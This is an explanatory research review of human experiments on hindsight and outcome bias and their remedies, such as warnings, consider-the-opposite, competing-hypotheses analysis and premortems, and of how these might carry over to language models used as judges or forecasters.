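In the first of his 1975 experiments, Fischhoff gave students at two Israeli universities short passages about unfamiliar episodes, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the passage. Others also read one of four possible endings, presented as true, although three of the four were false. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been. Students who had read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. Reading an ending raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

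The question didn't tell students to set the ending aside, but only 2.1% of those who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100%. Unlike GPT-6.1 Sol, which always answered 100% to a similar question in Jhang's experiment, the students seem to have understood that they were being asked how likely the ending had been, and they still overestimated it.

In Fischhoff's second experiment, another 80 students read the passages with endings and were told to answer as if they did not know what had happened. Knowing the ending still raised the probability they gave it by an average of 9.2 points, not significantly less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. In a third experiment, students guessed how other students who didn't know the ending had answered. Those who knew an ending rated it 8.7 points more likely than those who did not. By contrast, Jhang's instruction to ignore the outcome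 brought most models' answers close to their forecasts.

The students also rated the relevance of each statement in the passage. One statement was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one group, students who had read of a British victory gave it an average of 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 for those who had read no ending and 4.11 for those who had read of a Gurkha victory. The ending changed which facts seemed important, and the pattern was much the same among students who had to answer as if they didn't know the ending. If this also happens with a model, it may give reasons that fit the result even when told to ignore it.

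### Warning people about the bias

Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, used general-knowledge questions to test warnings. One question was whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese. People who had not seen the correct answer, Chinese, gave it an average probability of 13%. People who had seen it thought they would otherwise have given it 32%.

In the test of warnings, 109 volunteers saw 27 questions with the correct answers circled and said what they would have answered without that help. The first group read only the basic instructions. The second group also read a request to pay as much attention to the task as possible. The third group read a description and an example of the bias, and a request to avoid it.

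| What people read | Average probability for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| The questions without the answers (an earlier group) | 52.6% |
| The answers and the basic request | 62.2% |
| The same, with an appeal to try hard | 61.8% |
| The same, with a description of the bias and advice on avoiding it | 63.1% |

Neither addition helped. The advice to the third group included thinking of reasons for the wrong answer, so this was also an early test of consider-the-opposite. But people did not have to write their reasons down, so there is no way to know how many thought of any. They were also warned against overcorrecting, which may have made them hesitant to lower their estimates.

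*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) lists several other remedies that had failed by then, including rewarding unbiased answers and making tasks more personally relevant, so hindsight bias does not seem to come from a lack of motivation.

### Explaining how another result could have happened

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) had participants read about the designs of scientific experiments and showed some of them the results. Those who had seen a result were biased towards it. Conklin's *I Knew It All Along* (2022) cites this work as early evidence that people show less hindsight bias when they have to explain how a different outcome could have occurred.

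Roese and Vohs describe a similar test by Arkes and colleagues (1988). Clinicians read about a patient's symptoms, considered diagnoses such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease, and then learned which one was correct. Some also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true. Giving reasons reduced hindsight bias but did not eliminate it.

This procedure was easier than most alternative-generation prompts, because the experimenters supplied the diagnoses and the clinicians only had to find reasons for them. The clinicians also had to give a reason for the correct diagnosis, so the procedure was less one-sided than consider-the-opposite. The comparison group received no special instructions, so some of the improvement could have come from spending longer on the case, just as extra text can change a model's score whatever the text is about.

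Seeing a list of alternatives is not enough to prevent hindsight bias. Fischhoff's students all saw the four possible endings and divided 100% among them, but the ending they had read about still gained 10.8 points. According to Kamin and Rachlinski, Davies (1987) had more success by making people list facts that supported various outcomes. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) is a standard reference for consider-the-opposite, but it is less relevant here because it studied how people judge evidence when they already hold strong views, not when they know the result.

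Roese and Vohs explain why thinking of other outcomes might reduce hindsight bias. Learning a result brings to mind the facts that fit it, and people tend to stop looking once they have found one explanation. Explaining a different result makes them look further. But they also point out that some thoughts about what might have been increase hindsight bias. If a tennis player loses a match, thinking that she could have won makes the loss seem less inevitable, but thinking that she would have won if she had trained harder gives the loss a cause and makes it seem more predictable.

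A prompt that asks for alternatives can easily produce harmful ones. If a judge has to describe how a developer could have avoided an outage, it may name a precaution the developer skipped, which also explains why the outage happened. The best practices models wrote in the software dilemmas may have had this effect. A safer prompt would ask how the same release, with the same preparation, could have gone well.

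### Jurors who only had to imagine another ending

Kamin and Rachlinski tested whether a judge's instructions could reduce hindsight bias in a jury. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to work in winter and raise the bridge if the river threatened to flood. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the annual probability of a preventable flood was above 10%.

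One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The other two groups heard nearly the same evidence at a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. They had to decide whether the city was liable, using the same 10% threshold and only the information available when the city made its decision. In one version of the trial, the judge asked the jurors to consider how events could have turned out differently, and the defence lawyer asked them to imagine that there had been no flood. At the end, the judge warned them about hindsight and told them to think of all the ways in which the flood "may have happened differently or not at all".

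| Version | Decided that the city should hire the operator, or was liable for not doing so |
|---|---|
| Hearing before any flood | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Trial after the flood | 57.7% (15 of 26) |
| Trial with instructions to consider other outcomes | 56.0% (14 of 25) |

The instructions made no detectable difference to the verdicts or to the jurors' estimates of the flood's probability. With about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a useful effect. A simple 95% interval for the change in verdicts runs from a fall of about 29 percentage points to a rise of about 25.

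Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that the jurors may not have done what the judge asked, since the successful experiments had all required people to state reasons or list facts. They suggest a verdict form on which jurors would have to write out alternative outcomes. Conklin considers written exercises impractical in court, but a language model acting as a judge can complete one in seconds.

Some of the difference between the hearing and the trial could also come from jurors learning sensibly from the flood but applying what they learned to the wrong question. Suppose a juror thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, which gives an overall estimate of 10%. A flood in the bridge's first winter is three times as likely if the risk is 15%, so seeing one raises the probability of that figure from 0.5 to 0.75 and the overall estimate to 12.5%. A city deciding today should therefore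 hire the operator, but the estimate that matters for liability is still 10%, because the city had not yet seen a flood when it made its decision. Imagining a winter without a flood would not necessarily help the juror separate these two questions.

### Judging auditors after a company fails

An auditor checks a company's accounts, and investors may sue the auditor if the company later collapses. Experiments on such cases are useful because some ask people to rate the auditor's work, which is closer to a model judge's task than estimating a probability is. They also tested some of the most successful remedies for bias.

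Conklin reports that Lowe and Reckers (1994) reduced hindsight bias by having mock jurors rank the likelihood of alternative outcomes. In *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions*, Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1997) tested 157 American state judges, whose ratings of auditors showed hindsight bias. The researchers tried two ways of reducing the bias, and with one of them, judges who knew about a bad outcome rated the auditors about the same as judges who knew no outcome. Comparing against judges who knew no outcome is a more demanding test than checking whether the gap between ratings for different outcomes shrank.

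Later authors disagree about whether this experiment shows that imagining alternative outcomes helps. Roese and Vohs cite it as evidence for consider-the-opposite, while Conklin says that thinking of alternatives made no difference to the judges. If Conklin is right, a different remedy restored the ratings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can know a result without it distorting their ratings, but it only weakly supports imagining other results as the way to prevent that distortion.

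Clarkson and colleagues (2002) tested two instructions on how to evaluate auditors, both of which Conklin quotes. The milder one, which defined hindsight bias and mentioned that earlier research had found it in jurors, had no effect. The stronger one reduced the bias. It added that jurors know things the auditors could not have known, such as that a recession had deepened, and that using this information is "certainly inappropriate and unfair".

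Neither instruction asked for alternative outcomes. The stronger one prohibited jurors from using certain facts and gave examples of them. This may have corrected a bias, but it may also have changed the jurors' standard, since many people, including most participants in the 2023 surgery study, believe results should count. Either effect would be useful to a company that wants its model judge to ignore results.

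Conklin reports that telling mock jurors to avoid hindsight was ineffective in a patent case used by Mandel (2006). An inventor can get a patent only for something that was not obvious at the time, and Mandel's instruction also told jurors to disregard the inventor's solution when deciding whether it had been obvious. The instruction named the fact to ignore, as Clarkson's stronger instruction did, but it didn't explain why using that fact would be unfair.

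### Warning people before they learn the result

Conklin argues that most warnings fail because they come after people have read the case, when the result has already influenced them. In 2021 he gave 132 people one of two short cases. In one, a prankster with a fake gun gave his roommate's grandfather a heart attack. Before reading the case, half of the participants read a warning that people overestimate how likely an event was when they know it happened, with advice to read the facts as if they didn't know the outcome. Those who read the warning estimated the probability that the defendant's behaviour would lead to injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% among those who didn't.

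No group estimated the probability without knowing about the injury, so we can't tell whether the warning brought the estimates closer to blind ones. If blind readers would have said 50%, the warning pushed people too far. It told them the direction of the error, and they may simply have lowered their numbers. A blind group could have revealed this, as the blind test did for the warning that made GPT-4.1 more generous. The experiment also lacked a group that read the warning after the case, so the evidence that timing matters rests on a comparison with other studies, which used different cases and wording.

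### Professional judges and other experts

Legal training does not seem to remove the bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) gave 84 German judges a criminal case with or without its harmful outcome. Judges who knew the outcome considered it more foreseeable, and this made them more likely to find negligence. The experiment did not test a remedy. Since knowing the outcome affected findings of negligence through foreseeability, a prompt that corrected a model's judgment of foreseeability might also correct its verdict.

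Oeberst and Goeckenjan also argue that hindsight bias comes from deliberate reasoning. People look for a causal explanation of what happened, and show no hindsight bias when they are too busy to look for one. If this applies to models, more reasoning will not help unless the prompt directs it towards other outcomes. Step-by-step reasoning did increase bias in the software dilemmas. But in Jhang's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a smaller upward shift at high reasoning effort than at low.

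Other evidence on expertise is mixed. Roese and Vohs report that a 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to less hindsight bias, but that Guilbault and colleagues (2004) found no relationship when they combined more studies and defined expertise more strictly. A more knowledgeable model may therefore be no less biased.

### Why ten alternatives can be worse than two

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) and several related experiments found that thinking of ten alternatives did not help more than thinking of two. As Roese and Vohs describe the experiments, participants gave either two or ten explanations, some for the result that had occurred and others for an alternative result.

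| What people had to explain | Hindsight bias after two explanations, compared with ten |
|---|---|
| The result that occurred | Higher |
| An alternative result | Lower |

The usual interpretation is that people judge how plausible other outcomes were by how hard it is to think of them. Two ways a war could have ended differently come to mind easily, so a different ending seems plausible. By the eighth or ninth, people are struggling, and they conclude that the war could hardly have ended any other way. Similarly, when they struggle to explain the real result, it seems less inevitable. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend asking for no more than two or three alternatives.

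Sanna and Schwarz (2003) found that the effect disappeared when people could blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. Blaming the lighting would not have improved their explanations, so the feeling of difficulty must have mattered, and the effect can't be due only to the later explanations being weaker.

There is no good reason to assume a language model feels this effort. It can write ten alternatives as fluently as two, and the tenth takes about as much computation per word as the first. If effort is the only reason that asking people for ten alternatives backfires, asking a model for ten should not backfire.

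Asking a model for alternatives could still backfire for other reasons. The model reads its list before it gives a score, and it may take far-fetched items at the end as a sign that no good alternatives remain. It could also become less certain about each word as it runs out of ideas, and this uncertainty might affect its later answer the way effort affects people's. Or it might imitate people, since its training data probably include descriptions of this finding.

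An experiment could separate some of these explanations. One group of sessions would write ten alternatives and then score the decision. A second group would receive the same ten in the prompt, and a third would receive only the first two. If the first two groups both showed more bias than the third, the likely cause would be the weak items on the list. If only the first group did, the cause would be something about generating the list.

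Asking models to explain the actual outcome would also be informative. People who list ten explanations of what happened show less hindsight bias than people who list two. A model that responds only to the content of its list should show more bias with ten, because ten reasons for a failure make a stronger case that it was foreseeable.

### How well the findings replicate

Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 study give very different estimates of the bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded, using the as-if-unknown instruction with 890 people and finding an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two attempts failed. In one, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between people who knew the ending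 and people who did not. When they pooled all the comparisons in an exploratory analysis, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations. Both failed attempts also studied depressive symptoms, so they may come from the same project and perhaps should not count as independent.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the first experiment in Slovic and Fischhoff's 1977 paper, with 608 people. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives the effect as 0.40 standard deviations. This replication, the only one of the 1977 paper in the atlas, tested for the bias but not whether explaining another outcome reduces it. The evidence for the bias is therefore more recent and comes from larger samples than the evidence for the remedy.

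A test on models should first confirm that the model shows the bias on the chosen material. If it doesn't, a prompt can't reduce the bias and can only introduce a new error.

### Predictions for model judges

The human experiments suggest six predictions, each of which a test on models could contradict.

1. A general warning about hindsight bias will do little, but an instruction that names the facts the decider lacked and explains why using them is unfair will reduce the outcome gap. This follows the two instructions that Clarkson and colleagues tested. Models may respond more strongly than people to even a short instruction, as most of them did in Jhang's experiment.

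2. A warning will work better before the case than after it, as Conklin argues for jurors. There is a technical reason to expect this in models too. Most of them process a prompt from start to finish, so a warning at the end can influence the answer but not how the model processed the case.

3. Two or three written alternatives, each with a reason, will reduce the upward shift in a probability estimate without removing it, as in the experiment by Arkes and colleagues. Telling the model to consider alternatives without writing them will do less, as with Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors. This difference may be small in models that reason before answering, because they can write the alternatives in their reasoning.

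4. Alternatives that keep the decision fixed will reduce bias, while alternatives in which the decider acts differently will increase it. This follows the distinction that Roese and Vohs draw between imagining another result and imagining what would have prevented the real one.

5. If the finding of Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker carries over, ten alternatives will leave more hindsight bias than two. This is the least likely of the six to hold, because the human effect seems to depend on a feeling of difficulty. If ten do turn out worse, the quality of the later alternatives is the first explanation to check.

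6. Alternatives will correct probability estimates more than ratings of decisions, especially when the material already states the risk. In Kneer and Skoczeń's flood story, an expert's statement of the risk removed the outcome's detectable effect on probability estimates but not its effect on blame. The judges in the experiment by Anderson and colleagues are a partial counterexample, since one remedy returned their ratings to the blind level.

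The analogy between people and models is weakest in their initial bias. People who know a result nearly always err towards it in these experiments, and every remedy is designed to lower their estimates. With an ignore instruction in the prompt, the four commercial configurations in Jhang's experiment already gave estimates slightly below the blind forecast. Adding alternatives to that prompt could lower the estimates further, so a remedy that helps people could make these models less accurate. A test of the third prediction should therefore include the alternatives both with and without an ignore instruction, and compare each result with the blind score.

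The human experiments also measure averages over many people, each of whom usually makes a few judgments. A company may use one model for millions of judgments, and errors that would partly cancel out among different jurors would then all go in the same direction. A prompt that works on average across several models could still be harmful in the one the company uses.

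## Competing hypotheses and premortems, in people and in models

Kamin and Rachlinski suspected that their jurors had never really imagined another outcome, because nobody made them write one down. Two professional procedures do make people write their ideas down. In the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), an intelligence analyst lists several explanations and checks every item of evidence against all of them. In a premortem, a team about to start a project assumes the project has failed and lists the reasons. Both are easy to turn into prompts, but people normally use them before anyone knows the answer, while a model judge often has the result in its input.

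### How ACH works

Richards Heuer described ACH in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book based on articles from 1978 to 1986. The procedure has eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence for and against each one.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows. Work along one row at a time, rating how consistent that item is with each hypothesis.
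4. Revise the matrix, removing evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Draw tentative conclusions about how likely each hypothesis is, trying to disprove hypotheses instead of proving them.
6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or misread.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the less likely ones.
8. Name future observations that would support or undermine the conclusion.

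Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) describe the usual scoring in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. Analysts give ratings from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), but add up only the negative ones. They treat the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero as the most likely.

Suppose a website went down shortly after a software release, and an analyst is considering three possible causes.

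| Evidence | Fault in the new code | Network failure | Surge in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages timed out | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The outage began minutes after the release | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic was at its usual level | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Servers still running the old code failed too | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of positive ratings | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Total of negative ratings | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The timeouts fit all three causes, so they can't help the analyst choose, and step 4 removes them. The failure of servers that never received the new code is far more useful evidence, because it would be very surprising if that code were at fault. ACH therefore favours a network failure, whereas someone who counted only supporting evidence would blame the new code. Heuer wanted to counter this kind of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits the explanation one already prefers.

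Mandel and colleagues object that ignoring the positive ratings wastes information. In their example, five items of evidence have ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for hypothesis A, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for hypothesis B. ACH ranks B higher because −1 is closer to zero than −2. Suppose that each of the first four items is twice as likely if A is true, and the fifth is four times as likely if B is true. If the items are independent and the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the evidence favours A by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 / 4, or 4 to 1. ACH also has no step for base rates, meaning how common each explanation is before one looks at the evidence.

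A model judge could use the same matrix to assess whether a decision was sound. In the surgery case, the hypotheses would be that the physician decided well and that the physician decided badly. The operation carried an 8% risk of death either way, so the death does not help distinguish the hypotheses, and step 4 would remove it, preventing outcome bias. But ACH never clearly defines "consistent", as Mandel and colleagues point out. A judge might therefore introduce outcome bias into the matrix by rating the death as inconsistent with a good decision because death was unlikely, even though it was just as unlikely after a bad one.

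### Trials with analysts and students

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer's chapter on the method, calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Controlled trials don't bear this out.

The most detailed trial had 50 British intelligence analysts. Half were trained in ACH for half a day and then had to use it on a problem. The other half solved the same problem in their own way and were trained afterwards. Two papers describe this experiment. Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities the analysts gave, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, analysed the analysts' written working.

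The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 features were in each tribe, and which of those features the man had. For example, 90% of the Conda tribe were under 40, compared with 10% of the Acanda tribe, and the man was under 40. If the features are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46% probability that he was a Conda and probabilities of 31%, 15% and 8% for the other three tribes.

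| Measure | Analysts using ACH | Analysts using their own approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence could tell the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
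| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The differences in the first three rows were not statistically significant, and those in the last four were. ACH users were much better at recognising useful evidence, but their answers were no more accurate. The 95% interval for the difference in error runs from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it, so a large benefit is unlikely, but the trial does not rule out a substantial increase in error. Random guessing would have produced an average error of 33 points.

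Most of the trained analysts did not follow the method fully. Only 5 of the 25 relied on inconsistent evidence alone, and 19 also counted supporting evidence. The trial therefore tests ACH as analysts use it. A language model might follow the steps more closely, but it would then also discard supporting evidence, as the method requires.

Simple arithmetic worked better than ACH. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% reduced the average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. Part of the gain from averaging comes from moving extreme answers towards the middle, since averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it did not do for random numbers. Users of model judges could do both without changing the prompt.

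The evidence on whether ACH reduces confirmation bias is mixed. Dhami and colleagues found that ACH users paid more attention to whether evidence was useful and rated items as inconsistent more often. But they were no more likely to identify all four hypotheses, and the future observations they suggested were about as likely to confirm their conclusion as to contradict it. The task also gave analysts little reason to favour one tribe from the start, so there may not have been much confirmation bias to remove. Dhami and colleagues expect ACH to do worse on real problems, which are messier, but a defender could reply that people are more likely to start with a favourite hypothesis there, which would give ACH more bias to reduce.

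Other trials did try to give people a favourite hypothesis, by presenting evidence in stages that first supported one and later another. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes an early one. According to Dhami and colleagues, it had 24 participants, and ACH reduced confirmation bias only in those with no experience of analysis. Experienced analysts had shown less bias to begin with. In a 2016 experiment, Martha Whitesmith used a disguised version of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons programmes and found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the information.

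Confirmation bias also does not always appear. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), participants with and without ACH preferred questions about evidence that might clear the suspect, and the ACH group did not apply the method properly. None of these trials told people the answer beforehand, so none tested whether ACH reduces hindsight or outcome bias.

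### How a premortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in a 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, "Performing a Project Premortem". Just before a team starts work on a plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each until the leader has recorded them all, and the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

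Part of the benefit of a premortem is social, because people can voice doubts about a plan without seeming disloyal when the leader has asked for them. A single model answering a prompt is not part of a team, so this benefit may not carry over.

The other part is supposed to come from treating the failure as a fact. In experiments by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), people gave more reasons, and more specific ones, for an event that they had to treat as certain. Whether the event lay in the past or the future mattered much less. Klein cites these experiments and says that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. This overstates the result, because the researchers compared the number and kind of reasons and did not check whether they were correct.

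Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 people evaluate a university's plan for dealing with an outbreak of swine flu. One group did a premortem, while others wrote a critique, listed only disadvantages, listed advantages and disadvantages, or used no special technique. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than any of the alternatives, including listing only disadvantages, which suggests that assuming failure has an effect beyond that of looking for faults. But nobody carried out the plan, so we can't tell whether the lower confidence was more accurate. People are often too confident in their plans, so a technique that lowers confidence will tend to help them, but a judge that already knows a project failed has the opposite problem of too little confidence in the plan.

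### Explaining an event makes it seem more likely

When people explain how something could happen, they usually come to think it more likely. Ross, Lepper and colleagues (1977) gave people the histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain a later event in a patient's life, such as a suicide or a campaign for political office. Even after learning that nobody knew whether the event had happened, the participants rated it as more likely than people who had not explained it did. Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 American presidential election, and they became more inclined to expect the result they had imagined.

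The effect depends on how easily the event comes to mind. Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked people to imagine catching a disease. This made the disease seem more likely when its symptoms were easy to picture, but less likely when they were vague and hard to picture. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker's finding that ten alternatives can work worse than two follows the same pattern.

An alternative-generation prompt must therefore ask the judge about the result that did not occur. If the judge knows that a release failed, and the prompt tells it to assume failure and list the reasons, it will explain more fully what it already knows, and the failure will probably look more foreseeable. If the release succeeded, the same prompt is a form of consider-the-opposite.

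| Known result | Prompt likely to increase hindsight bias | Prompt likely to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The release failed | Why did it fail? | How could the same release, with the same preparation, have gone well? |
| The release went well | Why did it go well? | How could the same release, with the same preparation, have failed? |

A standard premortem is always about failure, so an average could hide its harm. For example, a judge might rate a decision 6.0 when blind to the result, 7.0 after a good result and 4.5 after a bad one. A premortem prompt might lower the last two ratings to 6.2 and 4.0. The outcome gap would fall from 2.5 to 2.2, and the average distance from the blind score would fall from 1.25 to 1.10. Both measures would improve, but the rating after a bad result would be 2.0 points below the blind score instead of 1.5. A test of a premortem prompt should therefore report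 the distances after good and bad results separately.

Asking for both results is a compromise, but the clinicians in the experiment by Arkes and colleagues showed less hindsight bias even though they gave reasons for every diagnosis, including the correct one. Hirt and Markman (1995) found that explaining any plausible alternative, not just the exact opposite, made people less certain of the outcome they had first explained.

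In the CIA book's chapter on hindsight bias, which is separate from the one on ACH, Heuer suggests a useful question for people who review past intelligence: would the opposite outcome also have been predictable from the information available at the time? If a reviewer could have told an equally convincing story about the opposite outcome, the evidence did not make the real one foreseeable. The question fits in one sentence and, unlike ACH, doesn't require a matrix.

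The direction is not a problem for a model that has yet to act. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models list possible harms, work out their consequences and set rules for avoiding them before answering a request. In a test of professional ethics, this prompt lowered the average harmfulness score of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, from 3.38 to 2.17 on a scale from 1 to 5. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the score was 3.50. The study did not ask models to grade decisions whose results they knew.

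### Premortem prompts in forecasting

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 additions to a simple forecasting prompt, including a premortem. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B) answered 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024. The answers became known only after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have recalled them from training.

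The premortem prompt asked the model to imagine two scenarios a year later, one in which the event had definitely occurred and one in which it definitely had not, and to describe what led to each. This is less one-sided than Klein's version.

The researchers measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and the four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. The table shows changes from the simple prompt, with negative numbers meaning less error. The main analysis accounted for differences between questions and between models, while the simpler analysis treated every forecast as independent.

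| Added to the prompt | Change in error, simpler analysis | Change in error, main analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would turn out this way | −0.019 | −0.014 |
| Start from how often similar events happened in the past | −0.016 | −0.011 |
| List reasons for and against | −0.014 | −0.009 |
| Premortem with success and failure | −0.013 | −0.008 |
| Imagine scenarios where the event does and does not occur | −0.012 | −0.007 |
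| Repeat the question before answering | −0.011 | −0.006 |
| Consider what would follow if the past had been different | −0.009 | −0.004 |
| Update a starting probability with Bayes' rule | +0.025 | +0.030 |
| Write five candidate answers and select the best | +0.028 | +0.033 |

In the simpler analysis, the premortem's improvement had a p-value of .019, which rose to .089 after correction for the number of prompts. In the main analysis, the improvement was far from significant. Only the two prompts at the bottom of the table had a clear effect in the main analysis, and both made forecasts worse.

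The row for repeating the question is the most informative. That prompt asks for no alternatives, yet it did almost as well as the premortem, so the small gain from imagining success and failure could come from writing anything at all before the forecast. The study wasn't designed to compare those two prompts, and repeating a question takes far fewer words than describing two scenarios, whereas a proper test would compare responses of equal length. The result is still a reason to be cautious about attributing the gain to the alternatives.

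The worst prompt also produced several answers, but unlike the premortem, it made the model choose one of five candidates. That choice discards any information from the other four about the model's uncertainty. A prompt for a judge should probably not ask which of several outcomes was the real possibility.

Imagining both outcomes in the premortem moved the models' forecasts slightly further from 50%. The average forecast was 15.4 percentage points away, compared with 13.4 for the simple prompt. This is some evidence against the worry that a model which has argued for every outcome will put every score in the middle. Veinott and colleagues' premortem, by contrast, made people less confident. A judge could still behave differently from these models, because rating decisions is a different task from forecasting public events.

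In a second experiment, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, a prompt that combined the premortem with the scenario exercise did not significantly change the error (+0.004 in the main analysis). All of these models are now old, and a current one might gain more from the same prompt or might already consider both outcomes without it. The larger limitation is that the models did not know what had happened. To test hindsight bias, researchers could reuse the questions, tell the models the results, and ask what probability they would have given beforehand, with and without the two scenarios.

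### Giving models a toolbox of techniques

In the July 2026 benchmark *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to propose hypotheses in 988 cases from six fields, including accident investigations and IT failures. The cases came from finished reports and papers, with the conclusions removed by GPT-5.4, one of the 15 models. Each model answered directly in one condition. In the other, it first chose from 12 analytic techniques, including ACH, a premortem and what-if analysis, and applied its choices in sequence.

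A judge model then compared sets of hypotheses two at a time, and the researchers converted its verdicts into ratings like those used in chess. The techniques raised the ratings of nine models and lowered those of six. The changes ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5 to a loss of 58 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the median change was a gain of about 6. By comparison, more than 360 points separated the best and worst models when they answered directly.

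The pattern is clearer by field. In accident investigations, 12 of the 15 models had higher ratings with the techniques, but in biomedical research, 13 of the 15 had lower ones. The accident cases allowed several hypotheses, while the biomedical ones called for only one. Techniques that produce many ideas may therefore help when the model can submit them all and get in the way when it has to choose one. Zhong and colleagues also noticed that some models wrote rich analyses but submitted only a narrow selection of their ideas. A judge that has to reduce its alternatives to one score is even more limited in what it can submit.

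The benchmark reports no separate result for ACH or for the premortem, so it can't show which techniques helped. The techniques also gave the models more steps and more text to work with, and no group had the extra steps without the techniques. A judge model rated how well-founded, distinct and useful the hypotheses seemed, but these ratings don't measure whether a model can ignore a known result.

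Two of the technique descriptions would still be useful to someone writing a prompt for a judge. In this toolbox's premortem, the model assumes that its leading hypothesis is wrong, rather than that a project failed, and works backwards to find the mistake. The direction of the premortem therefore depends on what the model currently believes. In what-if analysis, the model assumes that a different outcome happened and explains how it came about, so a judge that knows about a failure would have to explain a success.

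The cases could also be used to test for hindsight bias, since each describes a situation without its conclusion. An experimenter could restore the conclusion for one group of judges and leave it out for another. Human experts checked 60 cases and passed 92% of them. However, the original authors knew the conclusion when they chose which facts to include, so some hindsight may remain, as it did in the hospital summaries that Zhu, Li and Mao examined.

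### Whether a model can name what its answer depends on

A premortem works only if the reasons people list are the ones that matter. Reber, Reber and colleagues (October 2026) tested something close to this in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They define a crux as a factual question on which a model's own forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. To find the cruxes, they ran the same forecast many times and compared the written reasoning in pairs. They also asked a model to predict the cruxes before any forecast existed.

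One set of forecasts covered 59 American college basketball games. Each model forecast each game nine times, using reports on the two teams that the researchers had collected in advance. The model that predicted the cruxes could read all the same reports. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, it predicted that free throws might be decisive. One actual disagreement between the forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

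The predicted cruxes matched the real ones less often than if the researchers had shuffled the two lists together and divided them at random. The same was true for 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether an airline would file for bankruptcy. This second comparison was less fair, because the predicting model saw only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches.

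The "worse than random" result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two lists are written in different styles. Predicted cruxes tend to be broad and about the future, while the instructions for extracting real ones require specific, checkable facts. Lists that differ in this way will overlap less than two random mixtures of both. The result still shows that the lists differ, and that what a model says in advance will matter is a poor guide to what its answers vary with. Taking the cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better but still missed many.

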